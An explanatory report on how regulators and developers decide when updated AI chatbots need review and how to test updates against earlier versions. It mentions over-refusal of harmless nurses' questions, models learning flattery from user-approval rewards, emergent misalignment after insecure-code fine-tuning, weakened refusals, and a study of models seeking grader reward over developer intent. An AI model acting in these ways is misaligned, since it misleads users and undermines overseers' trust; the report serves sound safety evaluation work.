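An advance plan works well for a fracture detector because the software does one task and a few measurements cover most of what can go wrong. A general chatbot has no fixed set of uses. People ask it about tax, grief and computer code, and they start using a new ability as soon as they find it, even if the developer never advertised it. The monitor's maker could leave prediction out of its claims until the FDA had reviewed it, but a chatbot's developer has much less control over what people ask.

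Some updates are still narrow enough to plan in advance, such as retraining a model on more recent documents, with the same reward signals, so that it knows about current events. The plan could require better answers about the past year and a drop of no more than 1 point on older subjects.

Another is a narrow correction to what the model refuses to answer. Suppose a chatbot turns away 30 of every 100 harmless questions that nurses ask about drug doses. A plan could let the developer add up to 5,000 example answers on that subject and release the update if it meets three conditions:

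- It refuses no more than 10 of the 100 harmless questions.
- It still refuses at least 98 of 100 requests for help with poisoning someone.
- Its scores on a broad set of unrelated tests stay within 1 point of the reference version's.

Broad testing is necessary even when the training data is limited to a small, specific set, because narrow training can change a model's answers on other subjects, as it did in the insecure-code experiment.

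A new reward signal is much harder to approve in advance. It can affect how the model answers every kind of question, so the developer can't list all the behaviours it will change. If the signal rewards answers that users like, for example, the model may learn to be clearer or to agree with users. The plan would need a test for each possibility that mattered.

A developer could reply that reviewers should care about the model's behaviour, however the developer produced it. Device rules offer some support for this, since the FDA lists loss functions among the parts of a device that retraining might change. A loss function is the formula that measures a model's errors during training, so changing it is fairly close to changing a reward signal. If a company can change the loss function and still prove that its detector finds enough fractures, a chatbot developer could set limits for accuracy,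 flattery, harmful advice and responses to people in distress, and then use whatever reward signals it liked.

That argument is strong for a device with a narrow output. No matter how the company trains the fracture detector, its output is still a mark on an X-ray, and somebody can check whether the bone is broken. A chatbot can go wrong in ways that nobody thought to measure, and a new reward signal makes such failures more likely. Limits on behaviour are worth setting for chatbot updates too, but an update that uses a new reward signal should be reviewed even if it meets them.

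Adjusting the balance between existing signals is more promising. Drug companies can already get a range approved for a setting such as mixing time. A developer could likewise train and test models in which user approval counts for 20, 25 and 30 per cent of the reward, and ask reviewers to allow any weight in that range. In the earlier example of the blunt and the flattering answer, training starts to favour flattery when approval counts for more than 37.5 per cent, so the whole range would be below the turning point. A real model gives millions of answers and has no single turning point, so the developer would still have to run the broad tests on every update, and test the range again whenever it changed the base model.

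## What now triggers a full review of an AI model

No regulator yet approves advance plans for general chatbots, so the developer has to decide how much of the safety work to repeat for each update. Laws and company policies limit that decision by setting **triggers**, which are conditions that require the developer to assess a model again or publish a new report on it.

Existing triggers measure five things: the computing power used in training, the time since the last assessment, what the model can do, how it behaves, and the conditions in which people use it. A post-training refresh usually takes very little computing power but can change behaviour a great deal, so whether it triggers a review depends heavily on which of these a rule measures.

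### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. For a language model it is roughly six times the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens in the training text. A model with 250 billion weights and 20 trillion tokens of text therefore takes:

6 × (2.5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 3 × 10²⁵ operations

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, which can do a wide range of tasks. Another company that modifies the model may become the provider of a new one. Under guidelines the European Commission (2025) issued in July 2025, this depends on whether the modification causes a "significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". Systemic risks are large-scale dangers that come with the most capable models. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification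 takes more than a third of the computing operations used to train the original model.

For the model above, the threshold is 10²⁵ operations. A refresh of 10²³ operations, or about 67 billion tokens, reaches 1 per cent of it. Other laws set thresholds for total compute, and the same refresh makes little difference to those either:

| Rule | Threshold | After a refresh of 10²³ operations |
|---|---|---|
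| Another company becomes a provider (EU guidelines) | 10²⁵, a third of the original | 1% of the threshold |
| Presumption that a model poses systemic risk (EU AI Act) | More than 10²⁵ in total | The model had already passed it |
| "Frontier model" (California and New York) | More than 10²⁶ in total | 3.01 × 10²⁵, so still not covered |

The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on a given amount of text takes more operations on a larger model. A fixed threshold would catch modest changes to large models and miss drastic changes to small ones. But a company that doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it has to use a fixed threshold, which for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A company that used 5 × 10²⁴ operations to modify the model above would therefore become a provider if it didn't know the original compute,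 but not if it did.

Few companies will reach either number. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission expects modifiers to become providers only in "exceptional circumstances", and limits their paperwork to the modification itself. If the original model has systemic risk, however, the modifier must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce that risk.

The threshold is far too high to catch the damage that small updates can do. If each of the 6,000 examples in the insecure-code experiment had 500 tokens, the set would contain 3 million tokens. Training the model above on that set once would take less than a millionth of the compute needed to reach the threshold. A threshold low enough to catch this case would also catch almost every harmless adjustment.

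### Later training by the original developer

The one-third rule doesn't apply to a developer that updates its own model. The Commission counts a model's life from the start of its large pre-training run and includes everything the provider does to it afterwards. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes the result as "never a new model". If OpenAI updated one base model every month for three years and gave it a different name each time, it would still be one model under the guidelines.

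The Commission takes this approach because developers compress models, merge their weights and train one model on another's answers, so there is no obvious point at which a new model begins. The approach also helps safety because the provider's duties continue throughout the model's life. The provider must keep its technical documents up to date. If the model has systemic risk, the provider must also assess that risk continuously, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions.

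Compute also adds up over a model's life. Suppose a developer trained a model with 9.95 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵. A refresh of 10²³ operations would bring the total to 1.005 × 10²⁵, and the developer would have to notify the Commission within two weeks. This is the only compute trigger in the table that an ordinary refresh is at all likely to set off, and each model can set it off only once.

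The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models.

### Elapsed time

A provider can show that it complies with the AI Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code, drafted by independent experts, covers models with systemic risk. Each model needs a Model Report, in which the developer explains why it considers the risks acceptable. For its most capable models, the developer must give the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months.

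A deadline like this can catch gradual drift, because the developer has to look at the model again even if nobody has noticed a problem. It is less useful when updates come quickly. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant twice within about seven weeks of making it the default, so both updates could have fallen between two reports.

The six-month rule also has exceptions. A developer can skip the report if it will release a more capable model within a month, if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model, or if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed. Read strictly, the last exception would rarely cover a refreshed model, since a refresh is usually meant to change how the model behaves.

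AI companies used time limits in their own policies before the code existed, generally together with a measure of compute. They measured **effective compute**, which counts improvements in training methods as well as the number of operations. If a better method gets twice as much out of each operation, effective compute doubles.

| Policy | Compute trigger | Time trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Every fourfold increase | Every three months |
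| OpenAI, December 2023 | Every doubling, or a major breakthrough in algorithms | None fixed |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Every sixfold increase | Every three months of fine-tuning progress |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Fourfold increase, judged by automated tests | Six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements |

Anthropic's 2024 version compared a new model with the last one that had received a comprehensive assessment, which effectively served as a reference version. It also counted fine-tuning improvements accumulated since that assessment, so a series of small updates would eventually have required a full assessment even if no single update did.

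In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that system with Risk Reports, which version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy called for every three to six months (Anthropic, 2026). A Risk Report covers the company's AI systems together, not one release. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes two extra checks. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a report if the decision to go ahead rests partly on how much the company adds to risks that exist anyway. An outside party must review a report if it concerns a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has redacted a significant amount of the report before publication.

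The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July and keeps the Risk Reports. Assessing all the systems together makes sense for dangers such as the theft of model weights, which depend on the company's security as a whole. But an ordinary update doesn't need its own Risk Report, and readers of the next report may struggle to tell which update caused a change.

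### Material changes in capability or behaviour

The Code of Practice also contains the existing trigger most likely to apply to a refresh. A developer must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its case for accepting the risks. The listed examples include a material change in the model's "capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances", including one from further post-training. Capabilities are what a model can do, propensities are what it tends to do, and affordances are the tools and access it has. Serious incidents, near misses and discoveries that the original tests were unreliable also count.

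If the developer made the change deliberately, it has to finish a full risk assessment before releasing the changed model. It identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one, decides whether they are acceptable and, if they aren't, adds safeguards and starts again. The developer doesn't have to repeat earlier work that still applies, so the "full" assessment can be closer to what other industries would call a limited review.

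A refresh sets off this trigger only if the change is material to a systemic risk. The code names four such risks that every signatory must consider: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Training a chatbot to work for longer on difficult programming tasks could well affect the risk of cyberattacks. Training it to be warmer probably wouldn't affect any of the four risks, even if it then gave worse medical advice.

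The developer decides which changes are material. To inform that decision, it runs "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, at points set out in its safety framework. Those points might depend on time, compute, a stage of development or new access to tools. The AI Office receives an updated report within five business days of its confirmation. If the developer judges that a change wasn't material, the office receives no report, but the developer must keep a record of its key decisions and show it to the office on request. An American device company that writes a letter to file is in much the same position.

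California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has an even less defined trigger. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The section doesn't specify how much modification is substantial. Instead, large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a framework that includes "how the large frontier developer determines" when a modified model needs a report.

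A large developer could therefore define a substantial modification as a fourfold increase in compute, and no ordinary refresh would qualify. The definition would at least be public, and if the developer later made a material change to its framework, it would have to publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change. Smaller frontier developers also have to report on substantially modified models, but they don't have to write down how they decide which models qualify.

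The trigger doesn't by itself lead to a full review. A smaller developer has to report only basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, but it decides in its own framework which assessments to carry out.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses almost the same words as California's law, including "substantially modified". Unlike California's law, it requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it makes the decision. The bill also has a section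 on rule-making, so New York may be able to define "substantially modified" later.

California has no equivalent plan for the phrase "substantially modified". The California Department of Technology must review three of the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. Those three cover which models and developers the law applies to, and don't include "substantially modified". The department must consider whether outsiders could verify that a definition applies. That would also be a good test for modified models, because the public can currently check whether a developer has published a rule but not whether the developer has followed it.

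Company policies now base reviews mostly on a model's capabilities. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with such policies. The policies typically set capability thresholds, such as being able to help someone build a biological weapon, and require tests of whether a model is approaching one.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to every frontier model the company plans to release, but to an incremental update only if it brings an unexpectedly significant increase in capability. Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the company assesses later versions of a released model if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better.

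Both triggers are reasonable for catastrophic risks, since a change in tone adds little danger if a model can't help someone build a weapon. But an update that made a model more flattering without changing its abilities might not set off either one. Both triggers also mainly detect increases in capability, so they could miss an update that made a model more harmful by weakening its tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

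### Conditions of use

Under the AI Act's postponed rules for high-risk systems, a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Article 3(23) defines the term as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alter the intended purpose for which the provider assessed it.

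The Act's preamble refers to a change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system, while the definition covers a change as a result of which compliance "is affected". The difference could decide many cases. If "may" is enough, a company that retrains a hiring tool in a way it hadn't planned has to get a new assessment unless it can rule out an effect. If compliance must actually be affected, the company can first test the tool and then conclude that it doesn't need a new assessment. The FDA chose "could" for medical devices, which is the safer wording for software that behaves unpredictably.

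The article normally prevails over the preamble, so the narrower reading may apply. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a study from a Brussels think tank, appeared in June, when the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on the term. It notes that a system can become high-risk without retraining if someone starts using it for a sensitive purpose. For example, a company that uses a general writing assistant to sort job applications may have changed only the instructions.

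The definition doesn't transfer well to general-purpose models. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* that these models have no intended purpose that a change could depart from.

For such models, new access is a more useful trigger than a new purpose. OpenAI's framework requires the company to reassess a model when a significant change in deployment means the earlier safety reports no longer reasonably apply, such as releasing the model's weights or letting customers fine-tune it. The Code of Practice's triggers include new tools and more computing time per answer. These triggers would cover a chatbot that gained the ability to send emails, even if its weights hadn't changed, but not an ordinary update.

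### New cards, addenda and silence

What developers publish gives some idea of how they apply these triggers. There is no common rule for when an update needs a new system card, a shorter addendum to an old one, or nothing. OpenAI has done all three:

| Release | Documentation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | No system card |
| o3-pro, June 2025 | A reference to the card for o3 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | New system card |
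| GPT-5 Instant refresh, October 2025 | Addendum to the GPT-5 card, 24 days after release |
| GPT-5.1, November 2025 | Addendum to the GPT-5 card |

OpenAI's October addendum is a good example of how to document a refresh. It shows the refreshed model's safety results beside those of the 15 August version, so readers can see what improved and what didn't. It would have been more useful on the day of the release, when customers had to decide whether to rely on the new version.

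OpenAI's decision not to publish a system card for GPT-4.1 caused a public argument. The company released the model to software developers on 14 April 2025, and a spokesperson told TechCrunch that it would get no separate card because it was "not a frontier model". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, replied that system cards are the AI industry's main tool for transparency. Other critics argued that a model that outperformed GPT-4o at programming should have a safety report. Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, answered in May that GPT-4.1 introduced no new ways of interacting with a model and wasn't more intelligent than o3.

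OpenAI's argument was reasonable on catastrophic risk, because a weaker model is unlikely to create a danger that a stronger one from the same company doesn't. It was less convincing on behaviour, because a developer can't infer how a model behaves from how capable it is. Within about ten days of the release, outside researchers reported that GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers more often than GPT-4o after fine-tuning on insecure code. OpenAI partly responded to the criticism in May 2025 by opening a web page with safety results for its models, including GPT-4.1.

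Google had a related dispute over timing. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, called the release experimental, and published a model card about three weeks later. Under California's SB 53, neither company's explanation, that a model is experimental or that the developer has a better one, would now be enough by itself to avoid the duty to report. The law defines a frontier model by its training compute, including compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

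In February 2026, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. The model's system card treated it as highly capable in cybersecurity, and the Midas Project said OpenAI had released it without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that the company's own Preparedness Framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act independently over long periods. Such disputes will keep arising while companies write their own triggers, because the company that has to follow an unclear rule is also the one that knows what it meant by it.

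### Measuring the change in behaviour

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose comparing what the old and new models do. They wrote their study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, but the study doesn't represent the Commission's position. They accept that there is "no objective and meaningful choice" of the point at which an altered model becomes a different one. Regulators still need a cutoff, and the study offers two ways to measure how much a new model differs from the original.

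The first uses a capability profile, a method that Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) set out in a companion study, *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*. Evaluators give a model questions of graded difficulty and work out the level it reaches in each of four broad areas of thinking. They do the same for the altered model and add up the differences, ignoring whether each is a gain or a loss. In symbols, if the original's levels are *C₁* to *C₄* and the altered model's are *A₁* to *A₄*:

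distance = |*C₁* − *A₁*| + |*C₂* − *A₂*| + |*C₃* − *A₃*| + |*C₄* − *A₄*|

Suppose a refresh changes a model's levels from 4.0, 3.5, 3.0 and 4.2 to 4.2, 3.5, 2.6 and 4.3. The distance is 0.2 + 0 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.7. The average level hardly changes because gains in two areas offset most of the loss in a third, but the distance adds up the size of every change, whether it is a gain or a loss.

The researchers prefer this sum to the largest single difference (0.4 here) because it adds up over a series of updates. If a second refresh moves the same levels by a further total of 0.5 in the same directions, the model is 1.2 from the reference version. The sum can therefore detect cumulative drift, provided evaluators keep measuring from that version. If they measure from the predecessor each time, they will get 0.7 and then 0.5, neither of which exceeds a threshold of 1.

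The second method compares answers to individual questions. Two models can both get 80 of 100 questions right and still disagree about many of them. The study recommends a score called Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement, or CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Take two versions of a model that each answer 80 per cent of a set of four-option questions correctly, and that choose the same option 90 per cent of the time. If their answers were unrelated, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of the questions. Both would be wrong on 4 per cent and would pick the same one of the three wrong options a third of the time, which adds 1.3 points. Expected agreement is thus 65.3 per cent, and CAPA is (0.900 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653), or about 0.71. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. (The full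 version uses the probability each model gives to every option, not just its final choice.)

The two methods can give opposite results. An updated model may reach the same ability levels as before but answer different questions correctly, which lowers CAPA and leaves the profile unchanged. Or it may improve sharply on the hardest questions and answer the rest as before, in which case CAPA stays high even though the profile shows a real gain in ability.

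Pacchiardi and colleagues favour the profile because general-purpose models have many uses and a profile depends less on which benchmark the evaluators choose. That preference seems right for deciding whether a company has made a new model, but probably wrong for deciding whether a refresh needs a review. A profile might have missed the extra mistakes that Ibrahim and colleagues found in their warmer models, which standard knowledge tests mostly missed. Evaluators could detect the problem by looking at individual answers if they chose questions in which the user is sad or mistaken.

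The researchers acknowledge that a model's propensities, and therefore its risks, can change while its capabilities stay the same. Their "behavioural" test mostly measures capabilities for now, and they suggest adding a propensity profile in later work.

The study sets no threshold and leaves that choice to policymakers, who would first need data on how many updates each possible threshold would catch. The threshold also has to allow for chance, because repeated runs of the same model differ slightly. CAPA works best on multiple-choice questions, but chatbots mostly write free-form answers, and nobody had tested the proposed extension to those. Both methods apply only to the model itself, so a new system prompt or search tool doesn't count as a change, even though edits to Grok's prompt drastically changed its answers.

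### What compute is still good for

The best argument for using compute as the trigger is the cost of behavioural testing. A developer can estimate a training run's compute before it starts, and so knows whether a rule will apply. The estimate combines the size of the model and the amount of training text in one number, and nobody has to agree on a benchmark. An inspector could check the estimate against records of computer use without running the model, and a developer can't train a model to score well on it. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but considers it the most suitable measure for now.

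These advantages matter most for deciding which companies a law should cover, because a regulator needs a quick answer that outsiders can verify. They matter less for grading an update. Aviation's advisory committee rejected a single limit on weight, and training compute is an even weaker guide than weight to what has changed. Quantization, for example, uses no training compute but can alter a model's answers.

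Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest a way to make measures that take little effort more reliable. Researchers would apply one method of altering models at different strengths to several models, and measure how much each model's profile changed. For quantization, they might store each weight with 8, 6 or 4 bits. If the strength of the alteration predicted the change in behaviour well enough, regulators could set a limit on strength and reserve the more demanding tests for models that exceeded it. They would need different limits for different methods, and for adding and removing abilities, since removing an ability is much easier.

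This could work for quantization, where the number of bits describes most of what the engineers did. It is less likely to work for reinforcement learning. In the earlier example of the blunt and the flattering answer, the developer could train two models on the same prompts with the same amount of compute, and change only how much user approval counts toward the reward. One model would learn to flatter and the other would not, but every proxy based on cost or quantity would be the same for both.

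## Testing an updated model against the earlier one

Triggers such as training compute and elapsed time only help a developer decide whether to examine an update. To find out what the update changed, someone has to give the old and new versions the same prompts and compare the answers. Software engineers call this **regression testing**. After each change to a program, they rerun the tests it used to pass to see whether it now fails any.

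A new failure in an ordinary program usually means a new bug. But a language model's answers vary between attempts, and almost any retraining makes some answers better and others worse, so reviewers need statistics as well as a list of failures.

### Equal averages

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 prompts through both versions. The old version passes 900 and the new one 905, which looks like a small improvement. But the two versions pass different prompts:

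| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 860 | 40 |
| Old version fails | 45 | 55 |

Researchers call the 40 new failures **negative flips**. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a paper on image recognition, divides them by the total number of prompts, which gives a negative flip rate of 40 ÷ 1,000 = 4 per cent. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the number of prompts the old version passed, which gives 40 ÷ 900 = 4.4 per cent. Two published rates are directly comparable only if they use the same definition.

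To judge whether the average has really changed, a reviewer can use McNemar's test, which compares two versions on the same prompts. It ignores the 915 prompts with the same result both times and considers only the 85 that switched. If the versions are equally good overall, each switch is like a coin toss, as likely to go one way as the other. The test statistic is:

(45 − 40)² ÷ (45 + 40) = 25 ÷ 85 ≈ 0.29

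By convention, a result is statistically significant if the test statistic is above 3.84. Here, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 45 to 40 about two-thirds of the time. Much smaller numbers can still be evidence if the split is lopsided. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) illustrates the test with 20 tasks, on which a new method fixes eight failures and causes one. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about 4 per cent of the time.

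So the reviewer has no good evidence that the average changed. But the test would also find no significant change if 400 prompts newly failed and 405 newly passed. The flip rate shows what share of individual results changed, and the reviewer can read the 40 failed answers behind it. If 30 of them are about drug doses, the update has a serious fault that neither the test nor the flip rate would reveal.

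Real updates can change far more answers than this. Sheng and Lu compared successive versions of small open-weight models. Between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, accuracy on 3,000 difficult multiple-choice questions fell by only 0.6 points. Yet of the 951 questions Llama 3 had answered correctly, Llama 3.1 got 277 wrong, while it got about 260 right that Llama 3 had missed. An update to Google's Gemma raised accuracy on the same test by 14.2 points, but the new version still missed about a quarter of the questions the old one had answered correctly.

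These rates depend heavily on the test. The models had to pick an option without reasoning first and were often wrong, so many of their correct answers may have been lucky. On school mathematics problems, an update to Alibaba's Qwen failed only 2.6 per cent of those the earlier version had answered correctly. *MUSCLE* (2024) reports more negative flips in updates that brought smaller average gains. That is a reason to be careful with post-training refreshes, which are often meant to adjust tone and may barely change the average score.

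For now, developers have to rerun all the tests after an update, although predicting which answers it will spoil would take less work. Sheng and Lu tried to predict this from several signals, including the new model's confidence and how far its probabilities had moved, but no signal worked best across all tasks and updates. They also tried sending the riskiest 10 per cent of prompts back to the old model, which raised accuracy by 1.8 points in one of three trials and brought no net gain in the other two.

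### One try or several

Sheng and Lu recorded one answer per prompt from each version. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked the same two Llama models each of 2,000 questions ten times and compared the results with single tries. The single tries marked 329 questions as changed, but for 83 of them, or 25 per cent, the ten tries showed no reliable change. In all, the ten tries showed a reliable change on 425 questions, and the single tries missed 179 of those, or 42 per cent. Ten tries per question is expensive, but Cacioli estimates that three would have given fairly reliable scores.

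Repeated tries can also reveal a decline in consistency. Suppose the old version always gets the same 90 of 100 questions right and fails the other 10, while the new one gets each question right nine times out of ten. Both score about 90 on a single try, but the chance that the new version answers a given question correctly ten times in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. A nurse who relied on the old version for one of the 90 questions will now sometimes get a wrong answer.

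### How much worse is acceptable

A test that finds no significant difference doesn't prove that the new version is as good as the old one, because a small test often misses real differences. Drug regulators deal with this by reversing the burden of proof. In a non-inferiority test, the company has to show that the new product is not worse than the existing one by more than a set amount, the **non-inferiority margin**.

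The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) explains the usual method. Statisticians calculate a 95 per cent confidence interval, a range of values for the true difference that fit the data reasonably well. The new product passes if the whole interval lies above the margin. A product that is worse by exactly the margin then has a 2.5 per cent chance of passing.

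For the 1,000 prompts, the new version is ahead by 0.5 points. The uncertainty depends on how many prompts switched:

standard error ≈ √(40 + 45) ÷ 1,000 = 0.92 points

95% interval = 0.5 ± 1.96 × 0.92, or from −1.3 to +2.3 points

The update passes if the developer set a margin of 2 points. It fails with a margin of 1 point, even though it scored higher than the old version, because the data can't rule out a loss of 1.3 points. The developer must therefore choose the margin before seeing the results, as the FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) requires for drugs.

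A stricter margin needs more prompts. If the versions are truly equal and the developer wants an 80 per cent chance of passing, the number is roughly:

prompts = 7.85 × share of prompts that switch ÷ margin²

With 8.5 per cent of prompts switching and a margin of 1 point, the test needs 7.85 × 0.085 ÷ 0.01², or about 6,700 prompts. A margin of 2 points needs about 1,700, and a margin of half a point about 27,000. Testing the versions on different prompts would take about 14,100 for each version at the 1-point margin, because differences in difficulty between prompts would no longer cancel out. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found a similar saving across 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard, where using the same prompts cut the number required by a median factor of 2.15.

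A product can pass a non-inferiority test while being measurably worse than the one it is compared with. The FDA gives the example of a drug whose whole confidence interval shows it to be worse, but by less than the allowed margin. A developer might reasonably accept such a loss in the style of a model's answers in exchange for an improvement elsewhere, but should be much less willing to accept it in advice to someone who is suicidal. The accepted losses can also add up if the developer compares each update only with its predecessor.

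### Proof of safety and absence of proof

Harmful updates can get through if developers release every update unless tests show harm, an approach many would find natural. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, simulated tests on 32 groups of cases, such as different languages or types of customer, with 512 examples in each. In one group, the new model was slightly worse than the tolerance allowed. A rule that blocked only updates with detected harm released this model in 99.7 per cent of trials, while a non-inferiority test released it in 2.6 per cent.

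The first rule fails so often because it lets an update pass when the evidence is unclear. A developer that checks more groups normally requires stronger evidence before calling a drop in any one group real, to limit false alarms, and this makes real drops harder to detect. A non-inferiority test requires every group to pass, so the developer can check more groups without making it easier for a harmful update to pass.

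Good updates often fail the strict test too. If an update is as good as the old model in ten groups and has an 80 per cent chance of passing in each, it passes in all ten only 11 per cent of the time (0.8¹⁰, if the results are independent). When Zhang and colleagues tried their procedure on a small public dataset of digits, it kept the old model every time because there was too little data to prove the new one acceptable. A developer that can't run thousands of prompts per group should limit the strict test to the groups where worse performance would do the most harm.

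The procedure also separates the search for a good model from the decision to release it. The developer first fixes the groups, scores and margins. It can then compare any number of candidate models on development data, but must choose one and freeze it before running the release test on fresh prompts. If the candidate fails, the old model stays in use and a repaired version needs new test data. In a simulation with 100 candidates that were all slightly too harmful, a developer that tested every one on the same data and released any that passed would have released at least one 97.5 per cent of the time.

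When people mark the answers one at a time, a developer who checks for significance after each answer and stops at the first good result will find a false improvement far more often than the nominal error rate suggests. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, offer a method that allows stopping at any point. The statistician starts with one unit of pretend money and, before each mark, bets against a hypothesis such as "the update brings no improvement". If the hypothesis is true, none of the bets is favourable, so the chance that the money ever grows fortyfold is at most 1 in 40. Reaching that amount is therefore strong evidence against the hypothesis. Several such series of bets together classify an update as improved, worsened or practically unchanged, with at most a 5 per cent chance of a wrong decision.

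The method saves human effort by having an AI judge predict each mark and choosing which answers people should check. It focuses particularly on answers the judge is confident about, since one confident mistake can change the result a great deal. Zhou and colleagues also warn that a judge can overstate an update's gains if it shares the biases of the signal the developer trained on. For example, if the reward signal and the judge both favour flattering answers, the judge will report an improvement. Human markers can share this bias, so they need instructions that separate accuracy from pleasantness.

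### Harms too rare to appear in a test

Some failures are so rare that neither version shows any during testing. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the **rule of three**, which drug safety specialists use in this situation. If a harm doesn't occur in *n* trials, the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its rate is about 3 ÷ *n*. At that rate, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no harm in *n* trials.

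With zero failures in 3,000 trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 ÷ 3,000, or 0.1 per cent. If 500 million users each have one relevant conversation, that rate would mean 500,000 harmful answers. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the test can't show that. To bring the limit down to 500 harmful answers, the developer would need 3 million trials without a failure.

The rule also applies within groups. If only 60 of the 3,000 trials involve a user with delusions, zero failures among them are still consistent with a failure rate of 5 per cent for such users. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real conversations. A thousand one-message prompts give little information about how a model behaves after three weeks of daily chats.

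*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) proposes a way to learn more from the same number of prompts by estimating the probability that each one will produce a harmful answer, rather than recording only whether it did. The highest probabilities in a set of prompts rise fairly predictably as the set grows, so the researchers could use 1,000 prompts to forecast the riskiest cases among 100,000, although the forecasts are sensitive to the choice of prompts. The method could also help compare two versions of a model. If neither version fails in testing but the riskiest prompts are ten times as likely to produce harm from the new version, the developer gets a warning that counting failures would not provide.

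### Why old results may not carry over

Rerunning only the tests related to a change can miss its effects on other behaviour. Betley, Tan and colleagues first reported the best-known example in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). After they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, it gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the training examples included a legitimate reason for asking for insecure code, such as a computer security class. The model had apparently learned from the context as well as from the code.

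Harmless training data can also weaken a model's refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues trained two models on an ordinary collection of instructions and helpful answers. The rate of harmful answers to dangerous requests rose from roughly 5 per cent to over 30 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from under 1 per cent to about 16 per cent for a small Llama 2 model. But the warmer models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained refused about as often as before.

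Later work has made emergent misalignment look more limited but not easy to predict. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* finds that a model can answer some test questions badly and others well, so a reviewer who tried only five questions could easily miss the damage. Varying the learning schedule produced no clearly better-aligned run that had learned the narrow task equally well. Early stopping worked better in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, so developers may be able to avoid the problem, but they can't count on it. Encouragingly, a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning helped to predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. With more work, that might help reviewers choose which questions to test.

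Continuing the same kind of training can also change why a model behaves well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examined saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. It tested whether the model was trying to do what its developers intended or what the **grader**, the automated process that scores its answers, would reward. The two aims usually lead to the same answer, so ordinary tests can't tell them apart.

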